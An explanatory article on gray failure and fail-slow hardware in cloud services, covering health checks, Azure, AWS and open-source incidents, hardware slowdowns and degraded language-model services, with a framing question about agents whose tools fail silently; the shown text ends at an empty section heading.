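# Gray failure and fail-slow faults in cloud systems, and what they imply for agents whose tools degrade silently

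## What is a gray failure, and why do health checks miss it?

A gray failure is a fault that harms the programs using a computer system while the system's own monitoring reports that the system is healthy. Engineers know the problem best from cloud services, which keep spare machines, disks and network links so that work can move elsewhere when a part breaks. The spares help only if something detects the breakage. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017) defined the term precisely in *Gray Failure* after studying incidents in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. From that experience they judged that gray failures lay behind most cloud incidents, though they published no count. Li and Huang (2024) still presented Azure cases under the same definition in a conference talk, also titled *Gray Failure*.

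A similar problem may arise for language-model agents, which are programs in which a language model works through a task by choosing one action after another. The model only produces text, so to look something up or change anything, it writes a request to a tool, an external program or service such as a database, web service or command shell. The code around the model, called the harness, runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. Suppose an agent that books train journeys asks a timetable service for departures, and the service returns last month's timetable with no error message. The model then receives a list that looks like any other.

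### How a service detects failure

Most services monitor their parts with heartbeats and probes. A heartbeat is a short message that a machine sends at regular intervals to show that it is running. A probe is a request that the monitor sends to a machine to see whether it answers. Both need a timeout, a limit on how long the monitor waits before it treats silence as failure, because a crashed machine cannot report its own crash.

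Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for running software across many machines, is a fair guide to current practice. According to Kubernetes' *Node Status*, each machine renews its heartbeat every ten seconds, and the control software marks the machine's condition as unknown after 50 seconds without a renewal. According to Kubernetes' *Liveness, Readiness, and Startup Probes*, the system by default probes each container (a program packaged with everything it needs to run) every ten seconds and allows one second for a reply. After three failures in a row, it either restarts the container or stops sending it traffic. A container that repeatedly fails two probes and passes the third therefore stays in service.

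These methods work well when a broken component stops responding, and much of the theory of fault tolerance assumes that it will. *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* (Schneider, 1990) defines a fail-stop failure as one in which the component enters a state that lets other components detect the failure, and then stops. The earlier *Fail-Stop Processors* (Schlichting and Schneider, 1983) also requires the processor to halt before the effects of the failure become visible, so that no client receives a damaged result.

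Assuming that machines fail only by stopping reduces the hardware a service needs. To survive the failure of *t* machines, the service then needs only *t* + 1 copies, because any copy that answers does so correctly. If a broken machine may answer wrongly, the service needs 2*t* + 1 copies and has to take the majority answer. Surviving two failures therefore takes three machines if they only stop, and five if they may answer wrongly. Schneider thought the stopping assumption sufficient for most applications, but advised designers of life-critical systems to guard against arbitrary behaviour, known as Byzantine failure.

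The slides for Huang, Guo and colleagues' talk *Gray Failure* place gray failure, in which a component appears to work but has a severe problem, between those extremes. Protocols that tolerate Byzantine failure would in principle cover it, but Huang and colleagues argued against relying on them, partly because of their overhead and partly because earlier work had shown that they handle merely slow machines badly. They also objected to any scheme that hides a failing part without detecting it, because nobody replaces the part and the number of bad parts can grow beyond what the scheme can handle.

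### The observer, the reactor and the client

In the 2017 paper's model, a system provides a service, such as storage, a network or web search, to clients. The paper calls a client an "app", a term that covers programs, people and other systems, so a storage service is itself a client of the network beneath it. Inside the system, an observer gathers evidence on whether the system is healthy, and a reactor acts on the observer's conclusion, for example by restarting a machine or routing traffic around it. Clients also gather evidence from their own use, such as how long a query took or whether a write to disk succeeded. Huang and colleagues use the term "differential observability" for cases where two parties reach different conclusions about the health of the same component.

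A system suffers a gray failure when at least one client finds it unhealthy while the observer monitoring it finds it healthy. The client and the observer can each judge the system healthy or unhealthy, and a lift in an office building, with a control room that monitors its motor, can illustrate all four combinations.

| Observer's verdict (control room) | Client's verdict (passenger) | The lift | Kind of case |
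|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Healthy | It runs normally, perhaps with a bearing that has begun to wear | No failure, or a latent fault |
| Healthy | Unhealthy | The motor has power and the control-room light is green, but the doors on the fourth floor will not open | Gray failure |
| Unhealthy | Healthy | A sensor reports a hot motor, and a technician repairs it overnight before any passenger notices | Early repair, or a false alarm if the motor was fine |
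| Unhealthy | Unhealthy | It stops between floors, and the alarm sounds in the control room | Crash or fail-stop failure |

Only the jammed doors under a green light are a gray failure. The control room and the passengers also disagree about the elevator's condition when the control room notices a hot motor early, but in that case the control room knows about the problem and can send a technician. When the doors jam, the passengers know, but the control room sees a green light and has no reason to send anyone.

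In the paper's smallest example, the same split occurs inside a single server, where one module handles requests and another sends heartbeats. Suppose the request handler locks up waiting for a resource that never becomes free, while the heartbeat module, which doesn't need that resource, keeps sending a heartbeat every ten seconds. A client's request times out, and so does its retry, but the observer still receives heartbeats and records the server as healthy. The reactor relies on that record, so it neither restarts the server nor steers clients away from it. This continues until somebody complains or the heartbeat module also fails.

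Replacing the heartbeat with a probe helps only if the probe exercises the part that is stuck. The simplest network probe in Kubernetes passes if a port is open, even if the container immediately closes the connection. An HTTP probe checks only the status code and ignores the body of the reply. The documentation recommends pointing HTTP probes at a dedicated health page with a minimal response. This sensibly keeps the probe lightweight, but the probe may then test very little of what clients use.

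Even an observer that measures real traffic can miss a gray failure by averaging over it. *Gray failures*, an Amazon Web Services guide now kept for historical reference, gives an example in which three clients see average response times of 50, 53 and 56 milliseconds. The overall average is 53, and an alarm sounds if it exceeds 60. The first client's average then rises by 40 per cent to 70 milliseconds, which may exceed that client's timeout, but the overall average rises to just under 60 and no alarm sounds. Averaging over more clients can hide a larger slowdown. If a hundred equally busy clients averaged 53 milliseconds, one of them could slow down by almost 700 milliseconds without triggering the alarm.

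Amazon met this problem during an outage on 22 October 2012. To keep the system stable while it recovered, engineers tightened the limit on how many management requests customers could make. They monitored the overall rejection rate and total activity, and both looked acceptable. But for a subset of customers, the limit was rejecting far more requests than the team realised, and many of them struggled for several hours to manage their machines. Amazon afterwards added monitoring of rejections per customer (AWS, 2012).

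### Why not make the checks stricter?

A more sensitive check raises more false alarms, and automation that acts on them can do damage. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes a case from the large Amazon outage of October 2025. A subsystem that checks the health of load balancers, the machines that spread traffic over many servers, had brought new machines into service before their network settings had fully arrived. Some checks then failed although the load balancers and the servers behind them were healthy. As results flipped between failing and healthy, automation kept removing good capacity and putting it back, which caused connection errors for some customers. Engineers ended the episode by turning off the automatic response. Rules such as "three failures in a row" are meant to prevent this, but they also let intermittent faults through.

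The observer also cannot measure everything that clients experience. A cloud serves many clients with different workloads, and Huang and colleagues considered it unreasonable to expect a system to track how each one uses it. They suggested probes that imitate common kinds of use, but warned that too much probing adds load to a system that is already struggling. They thought some difference between what the observer detects and what clients experience would always remain.

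### From latent fault to complete failure

Gray failure is often a middle stage between a minor fault and an outage. Huang and colleagues describe a typical course that begins with a latent fault, which the system suppresses and clients don't notice. In the gray stage, the fault has grown enough to harm clients, but the observer still reports that the system is healthy. Eventually the system goes down and the observer detects the failure too.

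One example of gray failure is a memory leak, a bug that makes a program keep claiming memory without giving it back. At first the machine has memory to spare. Later it runs short and requests slow down or fail, but it keeps sending heartbeats until it finally stops. An Amazon outage in 2012 began with such a leak. The week before, Amazon had replaced a server that collected maintenance data after a hardware failure, and some storage machines never received the new server's address. A reporting program on those machines kept trying to reach the old server, using up a little more memory as it did so. Amazon monitored total memory use, but its storage machines normally use all the memory they have, so an accurate alarm was hard to set, and none went off. At 10:00 on the Monday of the outage, a small number of customers' virtual disks were slow or stuck, and by about 11:00 a large number were.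 Engineers found the cause at 15:10.

AWS does not say how long customers experienced the slowdown before its monitoring detected the stuck disks, so the leak is a better example of the latent and complete stages than of the gray stage between them. The stages also don't always follow a fixed order. With an intermittent fault, a system can go from healthy to gray failure many times, and AWS notes that a failure the system has detected and masked may turn gray again if nobody removes the root cause.

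### Intrinsic and extrinsic gray failures

Some gray failures go unnoticed because the detector is poor. Huang and colleagues call these extrinsic, and better observation fixes them. A probe that passed through the request handler would have exposed the stuck server, and per-customer figures would have exposed Amazon's overly strict limit. Other gray failures are intrinsic, meaning that no single component has enough information about the system to detect the fault. For example, if a network device silently drops one packet in fifty, each sender sees an occasional loss, which is normal on any network, and cannot tell which device along the route caused it. Locating the fault requires pooling measurements from many senders and finding that the losses cluster on routes through one device.

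Many of the Azure cases investigated in the paper were reportedly intrinsic, though the paper again gives no number. An operator can repair a bad detector in one place, but addressing an intrinsic failure requires collecting and comparing observations from many parties, which can also help with extrinsic failures.

### Why "slow" or "intermittent" is not the definition

Huang and his co-authors asked practitioners what a gray failure is and put five of the answers on their slides. Four were a performance problem, a bug that comes and goes, a system that fails gradually, and a rising number of transient errors that reduces capacity. According to the fifth, a failure is gray only if people disagree about whether it is a problem, so a 2 per cent packet loss that everybody agrees is a problem isn't a gray failure.

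*Gray Failure: The Achilles' Heel of Cloud-Scale Systems* (2017) defines gray failure roughly as a disagreement between what the observer measures and what the client experiences. Symptoms such as slowness make a poor definition because they can occur whether or not anyone notices them. A slow disk that trips an alarm is an ordinary detected failure. So is detected fail-slow hardware, which *Fail-slow at Scale* (2018) describes as working but well below its expected speed. Many gray failures also have nothing to do with speed. A definition by symptom would leave the engineer with nothing in particular to do, whereas a definition by disagreement directs the engineer to the gap between the observer's measurements and the client's experience.

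An older definition, from Schneider, counts a component as faulty once its behaviour no longer matches its specification. By that definition, a gray failure would just be a breach that the detector does not check for. But specifications seldom settle the disputed cases. A 2 per cent packet loss may be harmless to a file backup but very harmful to a search engine that must wait for hundreds of machines to reply. Huang and colleagues instead let the client decide whether the system is failing. The drawback is that the same network can be healthy for one client and failing for another, and a client with unreasonable demands could put any system into gray failure.

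Leaving the decision to the client also means that the client has to notice the failure. Before the 2025 outage, Amazon had designed its support website to bypass the subsystem that supplied account data whenever that subsystem's responses were unsuccessful. During the outage the subsystem returned invalid responses instead, so the bypass did not help and the site locked out legitimate customers. Those customers at least knew they were locked out, whereas an agent holding last month's timetable may have no sign that anything is wrong. Does the model of gray failure still describe a tool that degrades silently while an agent is using it?

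## How do gray failures start and spread in large services?

The best records of what gray failures do once they begin come from large services. Huang and colleagues described four kinds of incident from Azure, with few figures and no dates. In all four, Azure's automatic protection against failure either missed the fault or responded to it in the wrong way.

### Redundant switches that drop packets

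A data-centre network usually connects its servers through several core switches, any of which can carry traffic between two distant servers. When one stops, the routing software sends packets through the others, so extra switches make the network more reliable. But a switch may also keep running while silently dropping some packets at random. The neighbouring switches, which are the observers here, then detect no failure, and the routing software keeps using the bad switch.

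How much this hurts depends on how programs use the network. To answer one user, a front-end server often sends smaller requests to many back-end servers and waits for almost all of them to reply. The number of smaller requests is the fan-out, *m*. Suppose the network has *n* core switches and each smaller request passes through one of them, chosen at random. The chance that a smaller request avoids one given switch is (*n* − 1)/*n*. The choices are independent, so the chance that all *m* avoid it is ((*n* − 1)/*n*)^*m*. The chance that at least one of them crosses the switch is therefore:

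1 − ((*n* − 1)/*n*)^*m*

If one of four core switches is faulty, a request with a fan-out of 1 has a 25 per cent chance (1 − 3/4) of crossing it. A request with a fan-out of 10, which involves ten servers, has a chance of about 94 per cent (1 − (3/4)^10).

Adding switches lowers the chance of crossing any given switch, but it also means more switches can go bad. The table shows both effects for a fan-out of 10, assuming that each switch independently spends 1 per cent of its time dropping packets.

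| Core switches | Chance of crossing one given switch | Chance of crossing at least one bad switch |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 94% | 3.7% |
| 8 | 74% | 5.7% |
| 16 | 48% | 7.4% |

In each of the three networks, a request to a single server would have a 1 per cent chance of passing through a bad switch. For a request split across ten servers, the risk doubles between the first row and the last, because the smaller requests spread over more switches. Huang and colleagues argued that redundancy can lower availability in this way. If bad switches stopped working entirely, the routing software would avoid them and each extra switch would help.

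Crossing a bad switch doesn't always delay a request, though. Suppose one of four switches drops one packet in fifty, and each smaller request is a single packet. A request with a fan-out of 10 then has only about a 5 per cent chance of losing a packet, and one with a fan-out of 100 has about a 39 per cent chance. Huang and colleagues wrote that a gray failure at any core switch would delay nearly every front-end request, but this is true only if the losses are heavy or the fan-out is very large. With losses this mild and a fan-out of 10, doubling the number of switches leaves the overall risk almost unchanged.

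### A virtual machine whose heartbeat bypassed its broken network

Cloud customers mostly rent virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share a physical machine, the host. In Azure, a program called the compute manager monitors them from elsewhere in the data centre. Each virtual machine passes its heartbeat through a local call to an agent on the same host, and the agent forwards it to the manager. The heartbeat therefore doesn't travel over the network connection that the customer's programs use. In these incidents, a fault such as a driver bug crippled that connection, but the local call and the agent still worked, so the heartbeats kept arriving.

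Huang and colleagues plotted one such incident, in which traffic in and out of a virtual machine fell soon after Azure moved it. The compute manager recorded the machine as healthy, except for a few moments when it recorded it as down because the customer had rebooted it to try to fix the problem. Azure detected the underlying fault well after the plotted period ended.

The paper proposed that the manager also use the performance counters inside the virtual machine, which showed the drop in traffic. It compared this to checking a patient's temperature and blood pressure as well as the heartbeat. Any single counter could mislead, since an idle machine also sends little traffic.

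### A full storage server and the cascade that followed

In Azure Storage, a storage manager decides which data servers receive new data. In one incident, a data server was badly short of capacity, but a bug in resource reporting hid this from the manager. The manager kept sending it data to write, and the server crashed and rebooted. The reboot freed no capacity, but the manager classed the restarted server as healthy and sent it more data, and it crashed again.

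Eventually a failure detector registered the repeated reboots, classed the server as beyond repair and took it out of service. Together with a flaw in the way Azure copied data between servers, this reduced total available storage. The remaining servers had to absorb the load, so more of them ran short of capacity and were taken out of service too, which led to what the paper calls a catastrophic cascading failure.

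A hypothetical example shows why such a process speeds up. Ten servers are each 80 per cent full. If automation removes one and the other nine take over its data, they become 89 per cent full. If it removes a second, the remaining eight are completely full.

The gray failure came and went during the loop. While the server was running but short of capacity, customers' virtual machines got disk errors, but the manager detected no problem. When the server crashed, the manager detected the failure too, but after the reboot it marked the server healthy again.

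The part of Azure that runs virtual machines recorded a rise in disk errors well before the storage side detected a problem, so anyone comparing the two records at the time could have acted before the cascade. Huang and colleagues recommended such comparisons but warned against reacting to every early sign, because most latent faults are harmless.

### Teams that blame each other for disk faults

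A virtual machine in Azure runs in a compute cluster, while its virtual disk is in a separate storage cluster, reached over the network. A fault in the storage cluster or the network can cut the virtual machine off from its disk and make it crash. If no detector catches the original fault, the detector in the compute cluster records only the crash and may wrongly attribute it to the software that runs the virtual machine.

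Huang and colleagues had seen teams for different subsystems blame each other for failures because nobody had clear evidence of the cause. A single crash was not enough to identify it, so they combined observations from many virtual machines, as one would to locate a device that drops packets. They mapped the machines' disk failures onto the layout of the clusters and the network, and traced many gray failures to overloaded storage or to unplanned reboots of the switch that serves a rack of servers.

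### A hundred partial failures

The four kinds of incident were chosen by people who worked on one company's cloud, so they cannot show which causes are common. Lou, Huang and Smith examined a larger sample in *Understanding, Detecting and Localizing Partial Failures in Large System Software* (2020). (Huang is also the lead author of the 2017 paper.) They defined a partial failure as a fault that leaves a program running but breaks or severely slows one of its functions. A partial failure is also a gray failure if it harms a client and the monitoring misses it.

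The sample came from five widely used open-source systems: the ZooKeeper coordination service, the Cassandra database, the HDFS file system, the Apache web server and the Mesos cluster manager. The researchers collected bug reports marked as critical, removed those that came from testing, sampled the rest at random and discarded complete crashes until they had 20 cases from each system. Because they excluded complete crashes, the sample cannot show what share of all failures are partial. It also contains only failures that somebody noticed and reported.

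The causes varied. The three most common, which accounted for 48 of the 100 cases, were errors the program was not written to handle, calls that wait forever, and faulty error handling, such as code that catches an error and discards it. In 71 cases, the failure required a specific environmental condition, a specific input, or a fault in another process. Tests before release rarely reproduce such conditions.

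In 48 cases, a function got stuck while the rest of the program, including its heartbeat, kept running. In a talk, Lou and colleagues described an example from ZooKeeper, which other programs use to coordinate their work. Clients could read data, but attempts to write or create anything timed out. The leading server had got stuck in a function that locked a piece of data and then waited for a write that did not finish. It still passed ZooKeeper's health check, replying "IMOK" when the monitor sent "RUOK". Engineers restarted the leader, but the symptoms soon returned, and its logs contained few clues.

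In another 17 cases, an operation became so slow that it was barely usable. In one, reading from a Cassandra database took more than 100 milliseconds after an upgrade, up from 6. In 13 more cases, part of the program became a "zombie", the study's term for a part that had dropped out of its normal loop or continued after an error it could not tolerate.

Fifteen failures were silent in a stricter sense. They lost or corrupted data, left copies inconsistent or produced wrong results, without any function hanging or raising an error that would have exposed the problem. In one case, the Apache web server could answer a request for a JavaScript file with a response labelled as a PNG image. A client calling a stuck function can at least time out, but catching a wrong result usually takes a detailed specification of the right one. The true share of silent failures may well be higher than 15 per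 cent, because failures that nobody notices are not reported.

Half of the diagnoses took longer than six days and five hours. The causes were often simple once found. In one Cassandra failure, developers needed almost two days to discover that one module had been blocked for several minutes and had held up other tasks. According to Lou and colleagues, the symptoms were often misleading, and the running program exposed too little about its internal state.

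The researchers then built OmegaGen, which reads a program's source code and generates small checks from it. The checks run alongside the program and imitate its riskier operations, such as writing to disk. When they reproduced 22 real partial failures, the checks detected 20, with a median delay of 4.2 seconds. The best handwritten detector caught 11. OmegaGen's checks did better because they resemble the program's real work. The tool looks mainly for operations that hang, slow down or raise an error, and its designers left logic errors that always give the same wrong result to testing before release.

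In *Efficient Exposure of Partial Failure Bugs in Distributed Systems*, Wu, Pan and Huang (2024) injected faults into the latest releases of six popular, heavily tested systems and found 20 new bugs that led to partial failures.

### Degraded answers from Claude in 2025

A language model offered over the internet is also a large service and can fail in the same way. Anthropic's Claude runs on several kinds of hardware and on several companies' clouds. In early August 2025, some users began reporting that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the reports to three overlapping bugs.

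The earliest fault began on 5 August, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a coming version that could take in much longer texts. At first this affected about 0.8 per cent of the model's requests. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic over its servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16 per cent. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during the period had at least one message misrouted. The routing was "sticky", meaning that a user whose request had gone to a wrong server was likely to be sent back there. Some users could therefore get a long run of bad answers even when only 0.8 per cent of requests were misrouted.

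The other two bugs arrived in late August. One occasionally gave a high probability to characters that did not belong, so a few users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an answer, or code with obvious syntax errors. The other sometimes removed the most probable next word from consideration. In December 2024 engineers had added a workaround for a related problem, which also masked this deeper bug. They removed the workaround in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the root cause.

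Anthropic tested changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements and spot checks, and released them to small groups first. It said these evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. An evaluation that scores only the end result can therefore pass despite earlier mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, and the three bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms, which looked like random variation.

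Anthropic opened an investigation in late August, about three weeks after the first bug appeared, and deployed a fix for the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the bug appeared. *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on Anthropic's status page, gives 4 September as the end of that bug. The postmortem gives a later date because the fix did not reach all of Anthropic's own platform until 16 September, six weeks after the bug appeared. According to both documents, users' reports helped isolate the bugs.

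The incident fits the definition of gray failure, with users as the clients and the evaluations as the observer. Unlike the compute manager in Azure, Anthropic heard from the affected clients early, but it could not distinguish their reports from the usual complaints. When complaints jumped on 29 August, it did not immediately connect them to that day's traffic change.

### How far can a provider trust complaints?

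Complaints about language models are noisy evidence of faults. *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?*, an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, reports on a study by Zihan Chen, Di Zhu and Lei Nico Zheng of more than 1.2 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. Among pairs of models that had not changed, the share of visitors who rated both answers as bad rose by about 1.7 percentage points a month. The researchers attribute this to rising expectations, as people got used to better models. A provider that treated every rise in complaints as a sign of a fault would therefore often search for bugs that do not exist.

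OpenAI may have seen a case closer to that end. In autumn 2025, the team behind its coding agent, Codex, investigated complaints that it was getting worse. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reported that the team found no single large problem that would explain a steady decline. They found several smaller faults, and shifts in behaviour over time that new features had partly encouraged.

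The complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026 were justified. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traced them to three changes, the last of which Anthropic had resolved by 20 April. On 4 March, Anthropic had deliberately made one of these changes, lowering the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster, and told users so in the product. It reversed this change on 7 April after complaints.

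The change of 26 March is a better example of a silent fault. To save costs, Anthropic meant to delete a session's old reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour away. Because of a bug, Claude Code deleted it again at every later turn. The agent kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. The bug had passed human and automated code review, several kinds of test and internal use, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company. Once Anthropic began looking, it took more than a week to find the cause. It fixed the bug on 10 April.

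The underlying model service was unaffected throughout, as Anthropic immediately confirmed. That check did not cover the harness between the model and the user, where the fault was.

On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short, after weeks of internal testing without a drop in the evaluations. Two models then scored 3 per cent lower on one evaluation in a broader set, and Anthropic removed the instruction.

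A person using the service interactively has a chance to notice such a decline. InfoQ (2026), reporting on the reaction, quoted a Reddit commenter who said quality drops were obvious in interactive use but went unnoticed in automated pipelines until several tasks later. One comment is thin evidence, but the client in such a pipeline is another program, which may check far less than a person would.

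Providers sometimes report a decline themselves. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) that it was investigating a possible problem with three of its APIs, but its first notice gave no cause. On the same status page, OpenAI notes that its availability figures are aggregates and that individual customers' availability may vary.

### When recovery makes things worse

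In the switch and virtual-machine incidents, automatic recovery did nothing because the observers reported no fault. Clients on the faulty part suffered, but the damage did not spread to healthy parts. The storage incident went further because automation acted on wrong diagnoses. It repeatedly rebooted a server that lacked capacity, as if the server had merely crashed. The detector finally removed the server after correctly detecting that it kept failing but misidentifying the cause, so the removal passed the shortage on to the other servers. Automation also removed working load balancers in the Amazon outage of October 2025.

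Restarting is a sensible first response to many faults. Of the 100 failures that Lou and colleagues sampled, 68 lasted until somebody restarted or repaired the process. A restart clears a stopped thread or a lock that nobody will release. It does not add disk space or correct a bug that the same input will trigger again, and a verdict of "down" alone is not enough for the reactor to distinguish these faults. The ZooKeeper engineers who restarted the leader to no effect lost some time, but in Azure every reboot returned the server to the list of healthy machines, and the storage manager sent it more data.

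## How can hardware be slow without being broken?

Hardware can also harm a service by working correctly but far more slowly than normal. *Fail-slow at Scale* describes disks that ran at 100 megabytes a second when engineers tested them in an office, but at only 100 kilobytes a second in their racks. At that speed, a copy that should take ten seconds would take almost three hours. An observer that checks only whether a disk responds would record these disks as healthy, so a fail-slow fault can easily become a gray failure.

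### Reports from engineers' memories

Haryadi Gunawi and colleagues began the study because earlier papers had each described only about eight cases of slow hardware. The 2018 conference version covers 101 reports from 12 institutions, and an extended journal version covers 114 reports from 14: seven companies, four universities and three national laboratories. The smallest institution had about 100 machines and the largest more than 10,000.

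Engineers and operators wrote the reports as free text. They described incidents from 2000 to 2018 that they still remembered because the effects had been severe. The researchers counted each root cause once for each institution that reported it, so fifty slow network cards with the same damaged buffer at one institution would make one report. They left out expected slowdowns, such as a disk taking longer to read scattered data.

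The counts therefore show how many different things can go wrong, but not how often. Gunawi and colleagues acknowledged this, and added that they could not tell how much speed the hardware typically lost or whether its age, model or manufacturer mattered. They had wanted to do a quantitative study, but many institutions kept no suitable records or had no permission to share them. One large institution provided tens of thousands of maintenance tickets, but searching them for the word "slow" produced hundreds of results that had little to do with hardware.

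### Causes inside and outside the device

The journal version lists 125 causes, because some reports had more than one.

| Cause | SSD | Hard disk | Memory | Network | Processor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device errors and wear | 11 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 3 | 45 |
| Firmware (the device's built-in software) | 7 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 2 | 21 |
| Temperature | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Power | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 8 |
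| Environment | 3 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Configuration | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 10 |
| Unknown | 0 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 9 |

External causes (temperature, power, environment and configuration) can slow down a device that has nothing wrong with it. They account for 50 of the 125, or 40 per cent. (The paper's text gives 32 per cent, which does not match its table.) Where the cause remained unknown, operators had replaced the part, which was often cheaper than investigating.

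Solid-state drives (SSDs) mostly slowed down for internal reasons. In one case, a firmware bug delayed operations that should have taken tens of microseconds by exact multiples of 250 microseconds. For processors, 20 of the 27 causes were external. A processor lowers its speed when it overheats or gets too little power. In the reports, this happened because heat sinks weren't touching the chips or because a cooling system was inadequate at an altitude of 7,500 feet.

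### Four patterns of slowness

Gunawi and colleagues sorted the symptoms into four patterns.

| Pattern | Cases | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent slowdown | 61 | Speed drops and stays low until somebody repairs the device | A bad cable cut a connection from 10 gigabits to 100 megabits a second for almost two months |
| Transient slowdown | 19 | Speed swings between normal and very low | Machines slowed down whenever others in the same rack ran power-hungry programs |
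| Partial slowdown | 14 | Only some parts or operations are slow | A network lost 40 per cent of large packets and no small ones |
| Transient stop | 18 | The device occasionally disappears or restarts | SSDs vanished from the system and later came back |

Permanent slowdowns are the easiest to diagnose because the device is still slow when an engineer examines it. Of the 32 network cases, 25 were permanent and none was transient, while SSDs had eight permanent slowdowns and seven transient ones. Engineers can miss a partial slowdown if they test the wrong operation, such as sending only small packets over the network that lost large ones.

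Gunawi and colleagues considered transient stops extremely hard to diagnose, because a device that restarts typically leaves no complete record of why. One cause was an operator who liked to rock in an office chair next to a storage cluster, which repeatedly knocked drives out of their slots.

### How repairing errors makes hardware slow

Many of these devices were slow because they were constantly repairing their own errors. Fault masking hides an error from the software above by retrying the operation or repairing the result. This works well while errors are rare, but each retry or repair takes time.

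Server memory, for example, stores a few extra bits with each piece of data, which the hardware uses to find and correct small errors when a program reads it. At first only a few addresses are faulty, so corrections are rare and nobody notices the delay. As the memory deteriorates, more reads need correction, until most of them do and the delay becomes normal. In one report, correction was so frequent that operators considered the machine nonfunctional.

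Hardware can slow down sharply when it has to correct more errors. Suppose correcting a read error takes 50 times as long as an ordinary read. If one read in a million needs correcting, reads take 0.005 per cent longer on average. If one in ten does, they take six times as long on average. The program gets correct data in both cases, so checking the data would not reveal the slowdown.

Networks mask lost packets by resending them, but even a small loss rate can slow a connection sharply. In one report, a connection of 1 gigabit a second fell to 150 megabits with only 1 per cent of packets lost. Resending those packets explains little of the drop. Most of it comes from TCP, the protocol that most internet traffic uses, which treats a lost packet as a sign of congestion and sends more slowly. Gunawi and colleagues estimate that a 10 per cent loss rate cuts speed by a factor of 10 to 100. Loss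 rates in their reports ranged from 1 to 50 per cent.

A device that loses part of its capacity can slow down in a similar way. For example, an SSD sold as 1 terabyte may contain 1.5 terabytes of chips and use the rest as working space for rearranging data. As chips fail, the drive must still offer the full terabyte, so the working space shrinks. The smaller space fills up faster, and the drive spends more time clearing it.

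A component that stops completely can slow down others that still work. In one deployment, four machines shared two power supplies. When one supply died, the other could not run all four machines at full power, so their processors dropped to half speed. The operators needed days to find the cause because they couldn't monitor the power supplies.

### From a dead fan to a slow disk

The cause of a slowdown may be several steps away from the slow device. In one report, a cooling fan stopped, and other fans ran at full speed to compensate. (The paper places these fans in the same machine in one passage and in other machines in another.) The noise and vibration from the other fans slowed a disk. A hard disk reads data by holding a head over a narrow track, and vibration can push the head off the track, so the disk has to retry the read.

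The other fans responded correctly when one failed, and so did the disk when it was exposed to vibration. An engineer who removed the disk and tested it elsewhere would probably find nothing wrong, as happened with the disks that ran a thousand times faster in the office. Faulty fans caused that problem too, and engineers fixed it by putting a vibration damper on each of the eight screws holding a drive and replacing about a tenth of the fans.

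The effects can also spread far beyond the slow device. One network card fell from 1 gigabit to 1 kilobit a second and slowed an entire cluster of 100 machines. At that speed, a gigabyte that normally takes eight seconds to transfer takes about three months. Each machine in such a cluster has a limited number of slots for running tasks, and a task keeps its slot while it waits for data. Tasks on healthy machines that needed data from the slow one therefore held their slots for a very long time. As more tasks got stuck, the healthy machines ran out of free slots and new jobs could not start.

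### Why it can take months to find the slow part

Gunawi and colleagues also recorded how long engineers took to pinpoint the faulty hardware.

| Time to pinpoint | Conference version (101 reports) | Journal version (114 reports) |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 1% | 1% |
| Hours | 13% | 10% |
| Days | 13% | 11% |
| Weeks | 11% | 18% |
| Months | 17% | 23% |
| Unknown | 45% | 37% |

In about two-thirds of the journal version's reports that give a time, engineers took weeks or months to find the part responsible. Somebody may have noticed the slowness much earlier. The figures may exaggerate the usual delay, because engineers are more likely to remember a long and costly search, but the sample also leaves out every slow device that nobody ever found.

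The delay is partly because slow hardware is less common than hardware that stops, so neither software nor staff are well prepared for it. Staff may also make the problem worse. When one system that normally processed 2.8 billion measurements a minute began to fall behind, its operators added machines, and it slowed down further. After a month they discovered that faulty firmware was running the new machines' processors too slowly, while the system gave those machines as much work as the others.

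Engineers also have trouble reproducing the fault. One vendor tried for months at a sea-level test site, but the hardware slowed down only at high altitude. In another case, power-hungry programs slowed down neighbouring machines, and engineers took months to find the cause because neither the slow machines nor the power supply was faulty.

Sometimes nobody monitors the part that failed. Several organisations did not monitor network cables and judged their condition by the flow of traffic. When traffic slowed, they investigated the network cards and switches first. Different teams also tend to be responsible for machines, cooling, power and software, and each team has only part of the evidence.

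The clusters that train language models have the same problem. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyses a cluster of 504 GPUs. The machines exchange results at every step, so one slow machine delays all the others. The operators did not measure speed at each step, so they identified slow machines only by noticing that some training sessions ran slower than others. They detected failures mainly through error codes from the GPU driver, but a degraded connection between a GPU and the rest of its machine lowers speed without producing such a code.

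Slow training doesn't always mean bad hardware, though. Lin and colleagues, whom Lablup cites, found that slow workers affected 42.5 per cent of training jobs in the clusters they studied, but attributed this mainly to unevenly divided work and pauses in the software. When one faulty machine makes a training job fail or hang, engineers may spend hours or even days finding it, according to *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025).

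### How common are slow drives?

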